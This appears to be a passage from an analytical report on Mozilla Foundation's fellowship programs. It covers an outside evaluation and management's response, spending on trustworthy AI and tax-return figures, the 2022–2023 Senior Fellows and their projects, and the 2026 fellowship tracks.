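Mozilla had collected data on its fellows inconsistently, and staff called the process "very all or nothing". In its account of the program's spending, the Mozilla Foundation published a recommendation that every fellow and award recipient complete a standardized final report with direct questions about impact. Individual reports to program officers could show whether a project was on track, but without common questions it would be hard to compare projects or add up their results.

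Mozilla already collected this kind of information in some of its programs, such as Mozilla Open Source Support, which gives awards to open source projects. The evaluators warned against collecting too much, because Mozilla had committed to privacy and some projects involved vulnerable people.

Even good reports would miss some effects, because a fellow's work may influence a law or a company years later, and many other people will have contributed to the change. Byrd and Rankin therefore looked separately at fellows' careers, changes in the host organizations and effects on the wider movement. They relied mostly on interviews and selected success stories, which can show that a fellowship sometimes worked well but not how often. To track longer-term effects, the evaluators proposed a public database of projects and a "ripple map" of each program's influence on people and networks.

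### Management's response

Alotta and Elmasu responded to many of the criticisms when the evaluation came out. The table sets their plans beside the problems they addressed.

| Criticism | Mozilla's response in October 2021 |
|---|---|
| Fellows faced a "cliff" when funding ended | An alumni program, which staff were designing |
| Support varied between fellows | An "accompaniment strategy" to support fellows during and after the fellowship, more technical staff and a communications officer |
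| Some fellows were isolated | One cohort for all fellows, whatever their track |
| Terms were too short | Applicants for the next senior fellowships could propose their own timelines |
| Selection of Senior Fellows was opaque | An open call with a written job description |
| Fellows did not know Mozilla's goals | Focus areas for Senior Fellows tied to those goals |
| The program was too centered on the US | A diversity, equity and inclusion strategy that allowed for regional differences |
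| Data on results was inconsistent | Investment in data infrastructure and work on better measures |
| Hosts and fellows disagreed about roles | No specific measure |

The most concrete change was the redesigned recruitment of Senior Fellows, which had already begun. Most of the other changes were plans without a published budget or deadline. Neither manager committed to the standardized final report.

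The response was weakest on host organizations. Alotta asked how Mozilla should support fellows in organizations whose main work was not digital rights, but did not adopt the working agreement that the evaluators had recommended. The joint work plans of the 2024–2026 Tech + Society cohort later closely resembled the recommended agreement.

### How much money went to trustworthy AI

The evaluators also examined whether Mozilla's spending on fellowships and awards matched its new goal. The Mozilla Foundation published the amount that supported trustworthy AI in each year and its share of the total, but no total in dollars. Dividing the amount by the share gives an approximate total:

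| Year | Spent on work advancing the AI goal | Share of total | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3,448,954 | 35% | $9.9 million |
| 2020 | $4,482,477 | 63% | $7.1 million |
| 2021 | $1,640,120 | 66% | $2.5 million |

These figures cover awards as well as fellowships and exclude projects connected to sponsorships. The share for trustworthy AI rose while total spending fell. From 2019 to 2020, spending on AI work grew by about $1 million, but spending on everything else fell by about $3.8 million, from $6.4 million to $2.6 million. Most of the increase in the AI share came from those cuts. If the other spending had stayed the same, the AI share would have reached only about 41 percent.

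Mozilla published the 2021 figures at the beginning of October, so they probably do not cover the whole year. They are therefore not a reliable measure of how far spending fell during the pause.

Mozilla also used a broad test for what advanced the AI goal. When staff gave each project a single primary issue, trustworthy AI accounted for only 21 percent of investment in 2020, up from zero in 2015, when digital inclusion accounted for 42 percent. Much of the work counted in the 63 percent was therefore mainly about another issue, such as open source or digital inclusion, but also contributed to trustworthy AI.

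### What the tax returns show

The spending figures in the evaluation do not show how much went to fellows. Byrd and Rankin quote a Mozilla staff member as saying that Mozilla put $10 million into 200 fellowships over five years, which is the nearest thing to a total. That is an average of $50,000 each, less than the $60,000 base stipend reported for 2019–2020. The staff member's numbers look rounded, and he or she did not explain whether the $10 million included supplements.

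For 2021, the Mozilla Foundation reported its payments to fellows separately on its tax return, Form 990:

| Region | Fellows paid | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | $336,122 | $67,224 |
| Canada and Mexico | 2 | $203,492 | $101,746 |
| South America | 2 | $85,301 | $42,651 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4 | $71,905 | $17,976 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 | $62,311 | $20,770 |
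| South Asia | 2 | $36,752 | $18,376 |
| Europe | 2 | $26,416 | $13,208 |
| **All regions** | **20** | **$822,299** | **$41,115** |

The averages may differ from annual stipends because some fellows may have started or finished during the year. The 20 people probably include Tech + Society fellows as well as others working on trustworthy AI.

Fellows received about 19 percent of the $4,416,000 that Mozilla gave in grants that year. Including the nine grants to host organizations raises the share to about 23 percent. Much of the rest went to organizations, including universities that were adding ethics to their computer science courses. The grant total is well above the $2.5 million implied by the evaluation. The missing months of 2021 probably explain part of the difference, and the tax return also includes sponsorships and discretionary grants that the evaluators may have left out.

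The count of 20 may exclude people who held the title of fellow but were on Mozilla's payroll. ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax returns, lists a Fellow in Residence, Kathy Evans, among its best-paid staff in 2020. She received $112,237 in pay and $77,104 in other compensation, which was more than the reported base stipend for any track. This difference may help explain why other fellows suspected favoritism.

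The summary figures for 2020, 2022 and 2023 do not list fellows separately. The foundation's total expenses rose from $18.2 million in 2020 to $23.3 million in 2021, $30.3 million in 2022 and $39.8 million in 2023, but these totals cover all its spending, including campaigns and staff salaries. The 2022 breakdown by program area in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Mozilla Foundation* combines fellowships with awards under "leadership development". A count of fellows for 2020, 2022 or 2023, like the one for 2021, would require the grant schedules in the full returns. The foundation posts its 2022 and 2023 returns on its *Annual Reports and Financials* page.

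## Senior Fellows in trustworthy AI and tech policy, 2022–2023

Mozilla ended the pause with an open call for Senior Fellows, established experts who would each carry out an independent project on trustworthy AI. It appointed twelve people in two rounds. Seven began in March 2022, and Mozilla announced the other five in January 2023.

### The 2021 call

In its announcement, published shortly before the evaluation, Mozilla described Senior Fellows as people with "a significant body of work around a particular issue area" who would help shape the movement for a healthy internet. Seniority depended on applicants' work in their field, regardless of rank or job title. The fellows included university researchers, a campaigner and an artist.

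Mozilla wanted the fellows to work on three problems it thought were holding back trustworthy AI: bias against some groups of people, poor transparency in how systems reach decisions about people, and data governance (the rules on who may collect, keep and use data). Mozilla also asked for experts interested in open source tools and in the links between internet health and other social justice movements.

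Mozilla had offered this type of fellowship before 2022 and said it had sometimes used the title "Fellows in Residence" for it. According to Mozilla (2024), the senior program had run for six years by March 2024, which puts its start around 2018. Mozilla's *Senior Fellows* lists Renée DiResta, who studied misinformation on social media, and Guillaume Chaslot among the earlier fellows. Chaslot, a software engineer who had helped build YouTube's recommendation algorithm, used the fellowship to explore how such algorithms affect society.

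The main change was that Mozilla took applications for the position and brought the new fellows together as a cohort. Previously, it had picked people individually, which had led to complaints of favoritism.

### The cohort of March 2022

The first group consisted of six Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI and one Senior Fellow in Policy, Brandi Geurkink. The table gives the projects Mozilla announced and the years of service it later listed.

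| Fellow | Country | Announced project | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abeba Birhane | Ireland | Audits of widely used datasets, and ways to clean them | 2022–2023 |
| Amber Sinha | India | A regulatory framework for AI transparency | 2022–2024 |
| Apryl Williams | US | Harm from racialized algorithms on dating platforms | 2022–2024 |
| Bogdana Rakova | US | Computational contracts between people and technology companies | 2022–2024 |
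| Lori Regattieri | Brazil | AI's role in the climate crisis, and possible reparations | 2023–2024 |
| Neema Iyer | Germany | Guidance for organizations that want to pool data | 2022 |
| Brandi Geurkink | Germany | Data donations as a method of AI activism | 2022–2024 |

The terms varied in length, which fits Mozilla's promise to let applicants propose their own timelines. Regattieri's dates are odd, because Mozilla announced her with the others and soon reported that the whole group was starting work. She may have begun later than planned, or the listing may be wrong.

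As Mozilla's Senior Manager of Advocacy, Geurkink had created YouTube Regrets, a crowdsourced investigation of YouTube's recommendations. Mozilla appointed her before it opened its call for policy fellows, and did not say when it announced her appointment whether she had applied through the 2021 call. She was well qualified, but fellows who had complained about individual appointments might have wanted to know whether she had applied.

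According to Mozilla, Birhane, a cognitive scientist, was concerned that developers often train AI on datasets so large that few people know what they contain. Racist or misogynist labels in the data can then carry over into the models. She planned to publish audits of the algorithms that crop users' photos on platforms including Twitter, Google and Apple, and to use the results to recommend good practice for people who create and manage datasets.

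Williams, who teaches digital studies at the University of Michigan, was writing a book about race and online dating. She also planned to develop "algorithmic reparation", the idea that developers should recognize and correct structural inequality when they build or adjust machine learning systems, and in some cases get rid of a system.

Regattieri planned to study how social media algorithms spread climate disinformation and corporate greenwashing while playing down messages from environmental movements in the Global South. She wanted to work with Indigenous people, Afro-Brazilian quilombola communities and other groups in Brazil. She also planned a website for hosting their material, checking climate news and mapping how topics spread on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter.

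Sinha and Rakova looked for ways to make companies and governments answer for automated decisions. Sinha, a lawyer who then ran the Centre for Internet and Society in India, proposed "post facto adequation". The idea comes from administrative law, which requires public bodies to record reasons that support their decisions. Reviewers could apply a similar standard to decisions a machine made without human involvement. Sinha planned to examine the difficulties in areas including finance, health, content moderation and the justice system.

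Rakova, an engineer, focused on the contracts people accept when they use an online service. She planned an open source tool called Computational Terms of Service, which would add a way to settle disputes between users and companies. Her test case was recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see on many large platforms.

The last two projects concerned the public's part in overseeing AI. Iyer, the founder of the Ugandan civic technology group Pollicy, planned a practical guide to help African civil society groups and public institutions manage citizens' data together. She was responding to governments that had introduced digital identity and other biometric systems without consulting the public. Geurkink planned new projects in which people would donate their data for research, as they had for YouTube Regrets, and have a say throughout the work.

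Three senior fellows had already started when the cohort arrived, and each worked with one of Mozilla's own projects. Deborah Raji was piloting the Open Source Audit Tooling Project. Anouk Ruhaak, previously the fellow at AlgorithmWatch, had moved to the Data Futures Lab. Crystal Lee led the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, which helped universities teach ethics as part of computing.

### The tech policy fellows of 2023

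In 2022, Mozilla opened a separate call for Senior Fellows in Tech Policy, a subject that had its own track before the pause. Mozilla (2022) wanted people developing laws or policies that would support trustworthy AI, and suggested topics including transparency, digital advertising and election disinformation. The fellowship was fully remote, but applicants needed expertise in Africa, Brazil, the European Union or the United States.

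The announcement of the five successful applicants carries the date "Monday, January 9, 2022", which is evidently a mistake for 2023. In 2022, 9 January was a Sunday, and Mozilla describes the trustworthy AI fellows in the same announcement as already a year into their work. The new fellows had these plans:

- Jasmine McNealy, a US lawyer and scholar, would investigate how AI affects rural communities and those close to them.
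- Julia Keserű, the executive director of The Engine Room, would study bodily integrity, the principle that a person's body is inviolable. She wanted to see what technology regulators could learn from its use in fields such as health care.
- Kristophina Shilongo, a Namibian researcher, would recommend additions or alternatives to the African Union's plan for carrying out its data policy framework.
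- Lucy Purdon, formerly policy director at Privacy International, would work on reforming online advertising and study how targeted advertisements affect women.
- Tarcizio Silva, who had just finished a Tech + Society placement, would work on platform accountability, AI and racial justice in Brazil.

Purdon was based in the United Kingdom, which had left the European Union, so she was outside the four regions in the call. Mozilla seems to have applied the regional condition loosely or accepted her expertise in EU policy instead. Mozilla later listed Keserű and Silva as fellows until 2025 and the other three until 2024.

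### Pay and reporting duties

Mozilla did not state a stipend in its announcements of the 2021 and 2022 calls, possibly because it was reviewing how it paid fellows. It mentioned this review in *Senior Computer Science Fellow*, an undated advertisement for two senior positions in the Responsible Computer Science Challenge. The advertisement offered a "competitive stipend", and Mozilla hoped to publish more information later. Until then, applicants could ask about pay at their interview.

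It is also unclear whether the Senior Fellows were employees. According to the advertisement, fellows in the United States and Canada would join Mozilla's health plan, while those elsewhere would receive money for benefits as part of their "salary rate". The FAQ in Mozilla's *Nos financements* more explicitly describes a fixed-term employment agreement, an annual salary of $100,000 in local currency, paid time off and private medical insurance.

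According to those answers, applicants would hear the result in October 2024. But the answers also include the option of working 75 percent of full time, which is in the older advertisement but not in the other terms for 2024. Mozilla may have updated the date and left older terms in place. If so, some or all of the twelve fellows may have been on its payroll, and a count of fellowship grants in the tax returns would leave them out.

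The first detailed terms clearly tied to a particular round are for the 2024 cohort, so they don't establish what earlier fellows received. Mozilla's *Senior Fellows* sets the stipend at $100,000 a year for full-time work, reduced proportionately for half-time work. Fellowships could last 12 to 24 months, so the total stipend could range from $50,000 to $200,000. Tech + Society fellows in the same period received $60,000 a year.

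Mozilla also offered supplements for well-being, project costs and travel, but did not publish the amounts. Applicants did not have to submit a budget because, according to Mozilla's *Senior Fellows*, each fellow would draw one up with a program officer after selection. Fellows were responsible for their own taxes on the gross stipend, though Mozilla could withhold some where the law required it.

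Like the second Tech + Society cohort, Senior Fellows had to submit a work plan, hold regular calls with the program officer, and write a final report that included a budget report. They also had to send reports whenever the program officer asked, instead of a fixed midpoint report. Fellows could choose what to produce, such as a paper, a book or a conference, but Mozilla expected tangible results and regular public updates.

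The projects could not include lobbying, voter registration or intervention in political campaigns. US tax law bars charities such as the Mozilla Foundation from taking part in election campaigns and limits how much they may lobby. Fellows could still work on policy. Mozilla's *Senior Fellows* lists nonpartisan advocacy campaigns and helping to design policy and legislation among the work of earlier cohorts.

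For 2024, Mozilla sought up to ten fellows and no longer recruited separately for trustworthy AI and tech policy. Mozilla's *Senior Fellows* lists seven questions that projects might address, on subjects such as public services, labor rights and the enforcement of AI laws. Applicants had to show experience in public interest technology and present a project with a clear focus, timeline and expected impact. The selection process included interviews and could involve staff, former fellows and outside experts. Mozilla had publicly disclosed much less about the process when it appointed Fellows in Residence.

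### What the fellows produced

Purdon's study came out in October 2023. According to Mozilla's summary, it found that Britain's online advertising industry was "thwarting women's reproductive rights" and called for reform to protect women's health and digital rights. Purdon had planned to examine advertising's effects on women in commercial and political settings. Focusing on health instead made the study's argument to regulators more specific, but Mozilla's summary mentions no change in the law or in companies' practices.

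Williams's book *Not My Type*, which examines racial discrimination on Tinder, Bumble and other dating platforms, was published in February 2024. It was already forthcoming when she became a fellow, and Mozilla had planned for her to use it to start a public discussion. The fellowship therefore probably did more to help her finish and promote the book than to lead her to write it.

In the same month, Sinha published the third part of *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency*, in which he argued that principles of administrative law suited to governments' use of AI could also apply to some private uses. This took his project beyond public bodies, where the duty to record reasons is already familiar. Private companies generally owe the public no such duty, so extending it to them would be a larger change.

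The results of Birhane's audits are harder to trace in Mozilla's accounts. When it opened the 2024 call, Mozilla credited past senior fellows with having "raised the alarm about dangerous AI training data". This probably refers to Birhane, whose project was about such data. Mozilla did not say what the audits had found or whether any company had corrected a dataset because of them.

Iyer's project changed more than the others. Mozilla had announced a guide to managing data, but its later list of fellows describes a study of online violence against women in Africa and what social media platforms should do about it. Mozilla gives no reason for the change. Iyer is also the only one of the twelve fellows it lists for a single calendar year.

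Geurkink became the first executive director of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research at the start of 2024, while still a Senior Fellow. The appointment suggests that others in the field valued her work, but she had a strong record as a campaigner before the fellowship.

Mozilla published its own review, *Collaboration and Impact on Trustworthy AI*, in September 2023. Koliwe Majama, the senior program officer for the fellowships, wrote it with Jaselle Edward-Gill to reflect on the fellows' accomplishments that year. The review is not independent, since Mozilla had chosen and paid the fellows. It also appeared before Purdon's study and Williams's book, when most of the fellowships still had months left. Simply Secure's evaluation does not cover these fellowships because it stopped at mid-2020.

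### The 2026 program

For 2026, Mozilla offered up to ten fellowships in two tracks. Embedded Fellows work with a civil society organization, while Independent Fellows pursue their own projects, much as the Senior Fellows did.

| Track | Intended for | Stipend | Project budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | Technologists not yet widely known in their field | $75,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
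| Independent | People with a record of leading their own work | $100,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 |

Mozilla named seven host organizations and described the problem each wanted to solve. For example, Bellingcat, which investigates using public information, wanted someone to look for security risks in the tools that investigators use. Instituto Fogo Cruzado in Brazil wanted to automate its data collection on police violence and expand from four state capitals to 27. Applicants had to propose a project addressing one of these problems, then refine it with the host in the first weeks.

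If Mozilla filled all ten places and each host took at most one fellow, at least three fellows would be independent. The total cost would be between $1,075,000 and $1,250,000, excluding Mozilla's spending on staff, coaching and events.

Mozilla accepted nominations, including self-nominations, from 9 November 2025 to 30 January 2026. It then planned to contact eligible nominees about a letter of intent and a full application. Fellows sign a grant agreement, which makes their position clearer than that of the earlier Senior Fellows. They own the copyright and patents in their work, but must release code and non-confidential material under an open license.

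Reviewers for the new fellowships were to ask whether a candidate could realistically complete the project in 12 months, which suggests a term of about a year. Earlier fellows and Mozilla's own program officers had found that length too short.

Trustworthy AI was also no longer the central theme. The phrase does not appear in the request for nominations, which lists six subjects: auditing AI systems, privacy, climate justice, creators' rights, community control of data and open internet infrastructure. One of the seven hosts, the Unitary Foundation, wanted help with quantum computing.

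Mozilla said it would announce its new fellows in June 2026. In late July, Mozilla's *Supporting tech's next leaders* still listed only the 11 fellows of 2025, including Kristophina Shilongo from the 2023 tech policy group. The names of the 2026 fellows and the number in each track remain unconfirmed.
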